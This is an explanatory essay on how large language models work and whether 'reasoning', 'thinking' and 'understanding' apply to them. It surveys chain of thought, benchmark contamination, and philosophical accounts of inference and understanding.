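# Reasoning, thinking and understanding: what the terms mean and whether they apply to large language models

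## How language models produce text, and why the three words are disputed

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on LLMs. The first to become widely known, GPT-3, appeared in 2020, and its successors write software, pass professional exams and prove theorems. People who know these systems well still disagree about whether they reason, think or understand, partly because the evidence is mixed and partly because people use those words to mean different things.

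### Tokens and forward passes

An LLM is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple units arranged in layers, with a numerical weight on every connection between them. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The network's behavior depends on how the layers are connected and on the weights. Training sets the weights, and nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the network.

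A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. One run through all the model's layers, called a forward pass, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next given the tokens so far, written P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be".

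The network represents each token as a list of numbers, which every layer revises. The revision relies on an operation called attention, which mixes information from other tokens into the list, more from those that matter in the context and less from the rest. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the network to connect "it" with "class".

Each forward pass yields one token. Software chooses it, either by taking the most probable token or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities, then adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A 500-token answer therefore takes 500 forward passes, and the input to each pass is all the text so far, including what the model has already produced.

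### Pretraining, later training and reasoning models

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the network on text and code, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. At each point an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions and may respond to a question by adding more questions. Developers then train it on prompts paired with good responses, and after that on human rankings of its responses, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones.

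In 2022 researchers found that LLMs do better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt includes worked examples, or just a request to "think step by step", as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. The model then writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Asked what 12 pens cost at three for 2 euros, it might write that 12 pens make four groups of three and that four times two is eight, then answer 8 euros. The tokens in the chain of thought go back into the input like any others, so the forward pass that produces the answer can use those steps. Researchers agree that the answers improve, but the reason is less clear, according to *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a paper that objects to how the field talks about such text.

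A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, without a prompt that asks for one. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1, which Kambhampati and colleagues use to explain the training method. The method relies mostly on reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts. The developers collect many problems whose answers a program can check. In each attempt at a problem, the model writes a chain of thought and then an answer. The program checks the answers, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make attempts with right answers more likely and those with wrong answers less likely.

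The checker assesses only the answer, so an attempt that reaches the right number through a faulty step gets the same reward as one in which every step is sound. This is one reason researchers dispute whether a chain of thought shows how the model arrived at its answer.

Users cannot always read a model's chain of thought. R1 prints its own in full, often producing pages for a simple problem. OpenAI has withheld the raw text since o1, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, so what a reader takes for a model's chain of thought may be a summary.

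### Three disagreements in one

Two publications from 2026 show why the dispute continues. In February, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) catalogued many tasks on which LLMs go wrong, including some that are trivial for a child, though many of the underlying studies tested models that are now old. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its reasoning models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

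Nobody has to reject either fact to accept the other. People draw opposite conclusions from them because they are having three arguments at once.

One dispute is about what the word "understanding" means. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, mentions in the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* that a philosopher who spoke at her institute had divided understanding into 25 types. She also gives the example of a chatbot that can write a coherent and even beautiful short story but fails in odd ways when asked questions about it. Two people can agree on everything the chatbot did and still disagree about whether it understands the story, if one means the ability to compose it and the other means the ability to answer questions about it. To resolve this, they need to say what they mean by "understand" rather than test the chatbot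 further.

A different argument is about what the model does, which testing can help resolve. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a working hypothesis that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", in which the chain of thought makes the model more likely to produce text resembling solutions from its training. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". These claims about the process would conflict even if neither man used the word "reasoning". Tal Linzen, who works on language models at New York University and Google, makes a similar point in the same essay, saying he wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever anyone calls it.

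Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. Mitchell thinks the reasons matter, because a right answer reached for the wrong reason is a poor basis for trusting the next answer. Millière and Buckner trace many such differences to researchers' unstated assumptions. Someone who believes that no system can get meaning from text alone will regard the architecture and training data as decisive and see little point in test scores, while others will want to examine the trained model's behaviour or internal workings.

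In practice, a single objection can mix the three kinds of claim. A sceptic might say of the Erdős result that the model only combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. That may be true, since the proof applies known tools from algebraic number theory to a problem in geometry. But the sceptic might mean that combining known ideas isn't reasoning, which is a claim about the word, and an awkward one because mathematicians prize that sort of connection. Or the sceptic might mean that the model tried a great many combinations until one happened to work, which is a claim about the process. Mitchell raises that possibility and says she does not know whether it happened, because she has not seen how much text the model generated on the way or how many wrong paths it took. Or the sceptic might mean that we can infer little about a general capacity from one spectacular success, which is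 a claim about evidence.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists have long had a distinction that fits this last worry, between performance (what someone does on a test) and competence (the underlying capacity that the test is meant to reveal). Suppose an examiner reuses old questions. One student has memorised ten years of past papers and their model answers, another has learned the subject, and both get 95 per cent. Their performance is the same, but only the second student has the competence. The examiner cannot tell them apart from the marks, but can do so by changing the questions a little.

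A large language model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Buckner describe two ways this can happen. One is contamination: the training text includes a great deal of published test material, often with the answers. The other is that a test may contain superficial patterns that happen to go with the right answers. Mitchell describes a system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It still did well when experimenters left out the diagrams, because something in the wording of the questions went with the correct answers.

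She compares this with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when it could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans's skill was in responding to unconscious signals in people's faces as the taps approached the right number, rather than in arithmetic.

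It is just as easy to underestimate what a person or model can do. A child may fail a false-belief test, which checks whether she grasps that another person can believe something untrue, only because the wording of the question confused her. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to a base model that cannot give its answer in the format the test requires. The model may still assign a higher probability to the correct continuation than to the others. Comparisons with people are also often unequal, because human participants get instructions and practice trials, while experimenters frequently give the model only the question.

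So a score is evidence about competence, but further facts can show that a model is more or less competent than its score suggests. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating artificial systems, reports a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin that allows for this. A model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries". "Reliably" excludes lucky successes, and "appropriate conditions" allows for models that failed because of the test format. The definition also requires that the success not be a coincidence, which is meant to exclude memorised answers. It leaves open what it means for a model to try, as the quotation marks around "tries" indicate.

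### Wishful mnemonics

Names can mislead as badly as scores. In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". In programming, a mnemonic is a memorable name for part of a program. Paine (2009), in a blog post about the paper with the same title, explains wishful mnemonics as names for what the programmer would like the program to do, as opposed to what it does.

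*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's argument that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". The name doesn't change which instructions the computer executes, but people read it, and the researcher reads it most often. McDermott suggested that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead, and then try to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

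McDermott thought the General Problem Solver, a program that Herbert Simon, Cliff Shaw and Allen Newell developed in 1957, caused needless excitement because of its name. Course material from Calvin University quotes his alternative, "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher". Other programs stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, repeats McDermott's demonstration that this is much less impressive when STATE-OF-MIND is replaced with G1073, so that the program records that happiness is a G1073.

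Mitchell makes the same complaint about the names of tests. One widely used test of language programs was called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021 the best programs scored higher on tests of this kind than the people they were compared with, usually online crowd workers, and headlines announced that AI had overtaken humans at understanding language. In her view, the tests covered only very limited versions of the abilities they were named after, and many let programs succeed by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

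As Quanta Magazine's essay points out, "reasoning model" and "thinking tokens", a popular name for the chain of thought, can also be replaced with descriptions. The first becomes "a model that reinforcement learning has trained to write intermediate text", and the second becomes "intermediate tokens". The claim that such models get more maths problems right than their predecessors is unaffected by the change. The claim that a model thought harder about one problem than another becomes the claim that it produced more intermediate tokens. Whether producing more tokens amounts to greater effort, or tracks the difficulty of the problem, is then a question to investigate. Kambhampati and colleagues complain that researchers have treated the length of the text as a sign of effort or difficulty, and they blame the label.

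The usual defence of these terms is that everyone in the field knows they are shorthand. Mitchell answers that the public and the press don't know this, and that shorthand can unconsciously influence how experts think about their own systems. The essay in Quanta Magazine treats the issue as less serious, comparing "reasoning" with "horsepower", which nobody takes literally. The comparison is a little generous, because horsepower is a unit with a fixed definition that engineers can measure without reference to horses, while "reasoning" has no agreed definition.

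McDermott's test does not show that a program lacks the ability in its name, since G0034 might still turn out to implement some part of understanding. Unflattering names such as "approximate retrieval" deserve the same suspicion as flattering ones, because they also describe processes that someone would have to demonstrate. In either case, that person would first have to state what the ability consists of.

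## What reasoning is

To reason is to reach a conclusion from premises by steps that support it, or that the reasoner thinks support it. Philosophers often use the example of someone who remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained then the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) uses this example to ask what has to happen between the premises and the conclusion. Answers vary widely, and an LLM might meet the requirements of some but not others.

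Logicians classify such steps by how the premises support the conclusion. In deduction, the premises guarantee the conclusion, as in the rain example. In induction, they only make it more probable, as when someone expects wet streets after tonight's rain because every rainy night so far has left them wet. In abduction, someone adopts the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, as when they see wet streets in the morning and infer that it rained overnight.

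Boghossian (2018) describes an argument as a set of propositions, one of which is the conclusion, and an inference as a movement of thought. A logic textbook, for example, contains hundreds of arguments, but no inference takes place in it. An LLM that writes out the rain example has produced an argument, so the dispute is about whether it made an inference in the process.

Bad reasoning is still reasoning. Someone who sees wet streets and concludes that it rained may have overlooked the street-cleaning lorry, but he has still drawn a conclusion from a premise. Gottlob Frege's definition of inferring excludes such cases, because it requires the thinker to be "cognisant" of truths that justify the conclusion, and nobody can be cognisant of a justification that does not exist. Boghossian therefore amends the definition so that a person can infer from false premises, or infer something that does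 not follow. Because reasoning can be bad, a wrong answer from an LLM does not show that it failed to reason.

### Revising beliefs for reasons

One thought can cause another without any reasoning. Boghossian borrows a case from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which a man sees Aline, and his belief that he sees her makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The belief about Aline helped to cause the belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other. A more direct causal link isn't enough for inference either. A depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" may immediately and habitually think of all the suffering in the world, without inferring the second thought from the first.

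According to Boghossian, inference also requires the thinker to take her premises to support her conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason. This is his taking condition. In the rain example, she has to believe both premises, regard them as supporting the claim about the streets, and come to believe the claim because she regards them that way. If remembering the rain merely made her think of wet streets, she has not inferred anything.

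This is a demanding version of an older idea. The philosopher Gilbert Harman described reasoning as a "reasoned change in view", in which a person adds new beliefs, gives up old ones, or both. Reasoning about what to do similarly changes intentions, though Boghossian leaves it aside. John Broome, another philosopher, emphasises that reasoning is something a person does. The person applies a rule to the contents of her beliefs and constructs a new belief from them. Broome contrasts this with a "jogging" model, in which the person only rehearses the premises and automatic processes produce the conclusion.

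The taking condition helps to explain why some inferences seem impossible to make. The basic axioms of arithmetic entail Fermat's Last Theorem, but an ordinary person cannot infer the theorem directly from the axioms, even if she is willing to be irrational. According to Boghossian, this is because she cannot take the axioms to support the theorem without the proof. The condition also explains why a mathematician should worry on learning that her premises make her conclusion only probable, while a scientist need not, since the two took their premises to give different kinds of support.

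### The tortoise's objection

It is much harder to say what "taking" consists of. Treating it as a further belief, that if both premises are true then the streets are wet, leads to the infinite regress Lewis Carroll showed in his 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. In the rain example, the tortoise accepts that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, but asks why it should accept that the streets are wet. Achilles persuades it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the streets are wet. The tortoise asks the same question again, so Achilles needs a fourth premise, that if all three are true then the streets are wet, and so on forever. However many premises it accepts, the tortoise still has to move from them to the conclusion.

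Boghossian accepts this, and considers treating the extra belief as a background belief instead of a premise. But then he must explain the difference. The natural answer is that the conclusion does not rest on a background belief, but this relies on the notion he set out to explain, which is what it is for a conclusion to rest on something. Such beliefs also seem too sophisticated for many reasoners. Boghossian imagines a boy called Luke playing hide-and-seek, who sees his friend Drew's bicycle against a tree. Luke thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so he must be behind the hedge. Luke is reasoning, though he may have no idea what a premise is.

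Boghossian's preferred solution is that inferring means following a rule. This leads to its own regress, because a person following a rule apparently has to infer what it requires in the present case. He concludes that rule-following may be a basic notion that nobody can analyse further, and that reasoning may then be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is.

Other philosophers reject or weaken the taking condition. Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, says we should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference, and that we can understand inference without it. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, agrees with Boghossian that a reasoner must in some way appreciate that the conclusion follows, but thinks a feeling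 can be enough, without a belief about premises and conclusions.

An LLM that reasoned in Boghossian's sense would need beliefs to revise, and philosophers dispute whether LLMs have any. Millière and Buckner note that if LLMs have no beliefs, they cannot reason in this sense. The LLM would also have to draw its conclusion because it took the premises to support it. Asking the LLM for its reasons would not settle whether it did. Boghossian rejects the suggestion that premises are a person's reasons if she would cite them when asked. Her answer may be very good evidence, but the premises were her reasons only if taking them to support the conclusion led her to it at the time. Boghossian also restricts his account to conscious, voluntary reasoning by a person, and it is hard to say what would count as such reasoning in an LLM.

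### Sentence-like thoughts and logical rules

*Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) discusses the same rain example but argues that unconscious inferences matter just as much as conscious ones. Suppose you are so absorbed in a book that you don't consciously notice your front door open and shut, and a moment later you find yourself believing that your roommate is home. She is rarely there, and the person at the door is more often your landlord, but you know that he is abroad. An unconscious inference from the landlord's absence would explain your belief well, while a habit of connecting the door with your roommate would not.

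They also cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then saw p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to be aware of it. This made q easier to process. When the experimenters flashed q instead, p did not become easier to process. If participants had merely associated p with q, the effect should have occurred in both directions, but only the inference from p to q is logically valid.

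Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic unit of reasoning a bare inferential transition. A system makes one when it moves from one representation to another and meets these conditions:

- Both representations have parts, as a sentence does, and there is a right way to divide them. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into words, whereas you can cut up a picture of a banana anywhere and each piece still shows part of the scene.
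- The system has a built-in rule that takes it from representations with one structure to representations with another, and it makes the move because of that structure.
- No other factor is responsible for the move.

The rule has to be logical, meaning that it applies whatever the representations are about. The standard example is modus ponens, which leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Suppose an engineer builds a machine that goes straight from IT IS RAINING to THE STREETS ARE WET. The machine follows a rule, but the rule is about rain and streets, so this is not an inference. To infer that the streets are wet, the machine would also have to represent the conditional, "if it is raining then the streets are wet", and apply modus ponens to both representations.

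They call a rule "built in" if the system would always move in line with it unless something interfered, such as a memory limit or a blow to the head. The system does not need to represent the rule. This answers the tortoise. Modus ponens is a fact about how the system gets from its premises to its conclusion, so the system needs no extra premise.

The account separates bad reasoning from the absence of reasoning. If someone believes "if p then q" and "not q", and then thinks of p only because she associates it with "not q", she has not made even a bad inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose a way to distinguish inference from association. If you learned that bananas are really red and that an elaborate prank had fooled you, you would stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. A mere association between bananas and yellow would remain, and would weaken only as you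 kept encountering one without the other.

An LLM would therefore need sentence-like representations and logical rules that operate on their structure. These representations would have to be in the lists of numbers that its layers compute, not just in the text it reads and writes. Nobody programs modus ponens into an LLM, but training might still produce a system that has the rule, because a system has a rule, in this sense, if it would behave in a certain way across cases.

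### One procedure whatever the content

Long division and route planning use general procedures that are not rules of logic. They can count as reasoning if we keep the requirement of generality but drop the requirements for logic and sentence-like thoughts. We can explain generality using Shea's distinction, in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, between content-specific steps, which work only for particular contents, and steps that follow the same procedure whatever the content. Millière and Buckner's example of a content-specific step is an LLM that has learned to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the".

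Shea draws this distinction between two styles of computation and does not offer it as a definition of reasoning. In his view, a basic neural network learns a large set of dispositions to give certain outputs for certain inputs. He thinks this makes it a good model of how people do some tasks automatically, but that human-like intelligence requires more. Millière and Buckner use the distinction to explain how inference might differ from association.

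A system takes a content-specific step if it completes "it rained" with "the streets were wet" simply because it has often encountered the two together. Boghossian gives an example of an inference that does not depend on content. Suppose that if x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time, it has no Cauchy surface, and that x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time. You can infer that x has no Cauchy surface without knowing what either term means, and you did not have to learn this inference separately from the one about rain. An LLM reasons by this standard only if one internal procedure handles both cases. Whether LLMs have such procedures depends on their circuits, which researchers have begun to examine.

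Content affects human reasoning too. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. In the Wason selection task, a puzzle about how to check whether a rule holds, they do better when the rule concerns under-age drinking than when it concerns letters and numbers. According to Shea, human conceptual reasoning uses both content-specific and general-purpose computation. So it would be unfair to require that content never affect an LLM's answers. It is more reasonable to require that the answers depend partly on a general procedure.

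### Categorising by similarity

Buckner wants an account that covers animals, which can solve unfamiliar problems without language. He proposes a lower bound on what counts as inference. As Millière and Buckner describe it, the representations can resemble maps or models, and the rules can be heuristics that work well in the animal's environment. An animal can make a practical inference by recognising that its situation is similar to others it has learned to categorise and acting accordingly.

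A dog could have no thought of the form "if it rained, then the streets are wet" and still treat the road as wet, because the morning smells and looks like other mornings after rain. It could keep to the high side even on a street it has never visited. The unfamiliar street matters because a dog that had only learned to avoid one particular puddle would be repeating a memorised response.

An LLM would meet this standard if its internal vectors captured the structure of situations and it applied general procedures to them, instead of only activating memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. Of the four accounts, this one requires the least of an LLM, but it may be the hardest to apply. Because every new prompt resembles some of the training text in some way, users of this standard have to decide how different a prompt must be before success on it counts as more than memory.

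### An infant, a crow, a calculator and a recital

Four simple cases help show what reasoning is. An infant watches someone hide a toy in one of two boxes, sees that the left one is empty and reaches for the right one. A crow chooses a hooked twig from a pile of unfamiliar twigs because it resembles ones that have worked before. A pocket calculator adds 48 and 77. A student recites a proof she has memorized but does not follow.

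| | Taking condition | Bare inferential transition | One procedure whatever the content | Buckner's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Doubtful | Only if its thoughts are sentence-like | Yes, if it would do the same with any objects | Yes |
| Crow | No | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| Calculator | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Student | No | No | No | No |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The infant might be thinking something like "left or right, not left, so right", which would be an inference in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense. Or it might have a mental picture of the boxes and update it on seeing that one is empty, which would not be an inference in that sense. It would reach for the same box either way, so we can't tell from its reach which it is doing. The infant almost certainly fails the taking condition if taking requires a belief about support, but it might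 pass if Shea's feeling that the conclusion follows is enough.

The calculator meets a standard that the crow may not, since it applies the same method of addition to any numbers it can display. It does not make bare inferential transitions, because the rules of addition are about numbers and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are discussing transitions between thoughts. It probably falls below Buckner's lower bound too, because it doesn't categorise situations or decide what to do. So although the accounts become less demanding on the whole, a less demanding one does not always include everything that a stricter one does. Few people would say that a calculator reasons. Anyone who denies that it does can treat a general procedure as necessary for reasoning but not sufficient, and must then say what else is needed.

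The student is not reasoning on any of the four accounts, even though every line she recites follows from the lines before it. She may once have understood the proof. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that if someone repeats an inference often enough, it can turn into an association while still feeling like an inference. As with the memorised past papers, an examiner could check whether she was reciting by changing an assumption halfway through. If she was, she would carry on to the same last line. An LLM trained on text that includes many published proofs may also be reciting, and if it is, it is not reasoning on any of these accounts.

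### Definitions in machine learning

Machine-learning papers usually define reasoning more loosely. In their 2023 survey of reasoning in language models, Huang and Chang define it as thinking about something "in a logical and systematic way", using evidence and past experience to reach a conclusion or decision. They distinguish formal reasoning, which follows rules and principles, from informal reasoning, which is less structured and relies on intuition, experience and common sense. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, quotes these definitions and objects that they leave the meaning of the term unclear. It is also hard to reconcile defining reasoning as logical and systematic with including a kind that relies on intuition.

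Song and colleagues also distinguish formal from informal reasoning, and add embodied reasoning, which depends on physical interaction with the world. Their formal reasoning is the explicit manipulation of symbols by rules, which is close to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have in mind. Their informal reasoning is intuitive judgment based on heuristics and biases, which is closer to what Buckner wants to include. But they define a reasoning failure as a response that differs significantly from what one would expect in logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness. By this definition, a model that drew a conclusion from an outdated fact would have failed at reasoning even though its inference was valid.

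Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 300 papers for *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*. They report that researchers typically understand reasoning as structured transformations of information that lead to conclusions, solve multi-step problems or produce coherent intermediate steps. Taken literally, this definition also covers what a calculator does. They argue that reasoning in LLMs is a family of behaviours rather than a single capability, and that a model's performance depends on its size, its training, any external memory, the task and the method of evaluation. An improvement on one kind of problem may therefore come from a better prompt or a quirk of the test, and may not carry over to other kinds.

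Højer thinks that "reasoning" has become a name for a format of output, in which the model writes intermediate steps, when the definitions imply a logical process. To make the point, he describes an LLM as a Markov kernel, a function κ from the text so far, x, to the probabilities for the next token, written κ(·|x). The vocabulary is finite, and so is the amount of text the model can take in, so in principle one could write the whole function out as an enormous table. What looks like logic in the model's output then corresponds to regularities in that table. Højer proposes two ways to measure them:

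- V(κ(·|x), κ(·|t(x))) ≤ ε, where t(x) is a version of x with the same logic, and V is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of next tokens. A small ε means that irrelevant changes hardly affect the predictions.
- κ(y|x) ≥ 1 − δ, where y follows from x by a rule such as modus ponens. A small δ means that the model nearly always continues with what follows.

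If a model is given the two premises about rain and assigns "wet" a probability of 0.97, δ is at least 0.03. If rewording the premises lowers the probability to 0.80, ε is at least 0.17 and δ is at least 0.20. Pretraining trains a model to match its training text and does not require either number to be small, so Højer regards any logical consistency as a reflection of patterns in the data, with no guarantee that it will hold. He concludes that what people call reasoning in language models is not meaningfully different from statistical inference, which means generalising from a sample and, in machine learning, usually amounts to prediction. He would prefer researchers to call it "inference".

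Højer's complaint about the definitions is fair, but describing a model as a Markov kernel does not show that it fails to reason. A program written to apply modus ponens perfectly and print the result one token at a time would also be a Markov kernel, with ε and δ both zero for that rule. The description does not specify how the probabilities are produced, which is what the philosophical accounts disagree about. His case therefore depends mainly on his other claims, that training does not enforce logic and that models often violate it. He grants that nobody knows whether language models could enforce logical rules in principle, though he cites evidence that they cannot. If a lack of guaranteed consistency were enough to show that a system does not reason, people who accept bad arguments for believable conclusions would not be reasoners either.

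## What understanding is

To understand something is, roughly, to grasp how its parts are connected. A student may recite a proof and know from her teacher that every line is true, but we would still say that she does not understand it if she cannot see how any line depends on the ones before it. The review *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) notes that philosophers often begin with this idea but that their accounts quickly diverge.

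Understanding comes in degrees, because a person can grasp more or fewer of the connections. Someone who sees that the coffee spilled because a knee knocked the table understands the spill, and a physicist who could say how hard a knock it takes to tip the cup understands it better. So it is often more useful to ask how much something understands than whether it understands at all.

### Languages, events, subjects and people

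People speak of understanding very different kinds of things, including languages. *Meaning and understanding* (Rumfitt, 1998) describes an influential school of philosophers who treat questions about what words mean as questions about what it takes to understand them. Others explain meaning first, for instance in terms of truth or inference, and then describe understanding as recovering the meaning correctly. Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use suggests a practical standard, by which you understand the word "bottle" if you can use it appropriately in different contexts.

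Philosophers interested in knowledge have mostly written about two other kinds of understanding, which *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* distinguishes by their grammar. One is understanding why or how something is the case, such as why Caesar crossed the Rubicon. The other is understanding a subject, such as chemistry or politics, which involves many facts and the relations between them.

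Understanding a person may differ from other kinds of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a psychologist who has worked out exactly how Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears depended on one another. A long tradition in philosophy and history holds that this psychologist would still be missing how the world looked to Lincoln.

An LLM could do well at one kind of understanding and badly at another. If a chatbot uses "grief" correctly in every sentence, that is good evidence that it understands the English word. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbot understands why a particular widow is angry with her sister, and some philosophers would say it is no evidence that the chatbot understands the widow herself.

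### Knowing why without understanding why

You can usually pass on a piece of knowledge by stating it. If a clerk tells a passenger that the next train comes at 4:15, the passenger then knows it too. But a teacher who explains how type 2 diabetes works can't be sure her students will understand it, because they may believe everything she says and still not see how it fits together.

Suppose a plumber tells a tenant that a pipe burst because the water in it froze. The tenant now knows the cause, but if he doesn't know that water expands when it freezes, he has little grasp of how freezing burst the pipe. The philosopher Bradford Skow makes the same point with litmus paper. Someone can know that the paper turned red because it touched acid without understanding why it turned red.

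This matters for LLMs because their training text contains correct explanations of almost everything people commonly explain. An LLM that correctly explains why a pipe burst may be in the tenant's position, repeating what somebody wrote.

How much the tenant lacks is debatable. Stephen Grimm, a philosopher at Fordham University who co-wrote the 2026 review, points out that if your eyes are watering because you are chopping onions, you can understand why without knowing anything about the chemistry. If understanding always required knowing the underlying mechanism, most of our everyday claims to understand things would be false. Grimm also thinks one person can sometimes give another understanding just by telling them something. If you ask a colleague why she is late and she says "traffic", you understand why because you already know that traffic delays journeys. The tenant would also have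 understood the plumber if he had known about ice.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge or a separate achievement. In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) argues that it is a kind of knowledge, though he notes that nearly every major epistemologist who had thought seriously about the question disagreed. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, Grimm (2014) adds that we primarily understand the actual causal relationships in the world, rather than propositions about them.

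Others hold that we grasp logical relations among the things we believe. The difference matters for LLMs, because a system trained on text might capture how statements about pipes freezing go with statements about pipes bursting without grasping how freezing is related to bursting. The philosopher John Greco's distinction between the vehicle of understanding and its object weakens this doubt. Someone who studies a map of Manhattan can come to understand the streets. The map, which is paper and ink, is the vehicle of her understanding, and the streets are its object. In the same way, a system's internal representations could come entirely from text and still be about pipes.

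### What if things had been different?

Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation was dominant in the mid-twentieth century, thought that we explain an event by deriving it from laws of nature and the circumstances, which shows that the event was to be expected. Woodward's *Explanation* describes two well-known cases in which such a derivation is not enough to explain the event.

The first concerns a flagpole. If the pole is ten metres high and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, you can deduce that the shadow is ten metres long, and the deduction explains the shadow's length. You can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that high. The other case concerns a man called John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so you can deduce that Jones won't, but the pills aren't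 the reason.

Woodward (1997) proposes that an explanation should let us answer a range of "what if things had been different" questions by showing how the outcome would change if the conditions changed. This deals with both cases. If Jones had stopped taking the pills, he still would not have become pregnant. Waiting until evening would have lengthened the shadow without changing the pole's height, whereas a taller pole would have cast a longer shadow.

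For Grimm, "grasping" a connection involves being able to anticipate the effects of a change. A car mechanic who understands engines can tell whether and how a change in one part will affect the others, even in an engine she has never seen. Grimm compares the mechanic's mental representation of an engine to a map whose values can vary, so that she can change one and work out what else would change.

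The philosopher Alison Hills breaks the ability to grasp a reason into six. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives her list in general terms. For someone who understands why the pipe burst, it would come out as the ability to:

- follow another person's explanation of why it burst
- explain it in his own words
- conclude, from the fact that the water in the pipe froze, that the pipe would burst or probably would
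- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, for example that a full glass bottle left in the freezer will crack
- give the right explanation on learning that the pipe burst
- give the right explanation on learning that the bottle cracked

Hills grants that people have these abilities to different degrees and that some cases may require more of them. The tenant lacks several of them, although he knows the cause. So does someone who accepts on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim sense of how the two are connected.

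Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that such abilities don't set understanding apart, because ordinary knowledge involves the same kind of cognitive abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, you have to be someone who would have noticed if it had been green. The philosopher Christoph Kelp raises a different problem. He imagines a being that knows everything, including which facts follow from which, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. If this being understands everything, understanding cannot consist in manipulating what one knows. Someone who thinks understanding does consist in this will reply that the being understands nothing, and I see no neutral way to decide between the two views.

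A researcher can test a chatbot on every item on Hills's list, which makes the list more usable than talk of "grasping". But the training text also describes bottles cracking in freezers, so the chatbot's answers about similar cases are evidence of understanding only if those cases are not familiar from the text too.

### Whether understanding must be accurate

Nobody can know something false. Understanding why something happened seems to require truth in the same way. If you think an arsonist burned down your house, but faulty wiring caused the fire, you do not understand why the house burned down, even if your explanation is coherent.

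Understanding a subject, by contrast, seems compatible with some false beliefs about it. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives the example of a second grader who thinks that human beings descended from apes. Strictly, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape. The child's central belief is false, but she has some grasp of evolution, and a better one than a child who thinks that humans did not evolve. Copernicus wrongly believed that the earth's orbit is circular, but he understood the motion of the planets better than Ptolemy had.

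Scientists also use falsehoods deliberately. Physicists reason about frictionless planes, and about gases with no long-range forces between their molecules. Linda Zagzebski, another philosopher, mentions the standard figure for how fast objects fall in a vacuum, which ignores the pull of everything except the earth. She thinks that for most purposes we understand more by believing this figure than by struggling with the vastly more complicated truth.

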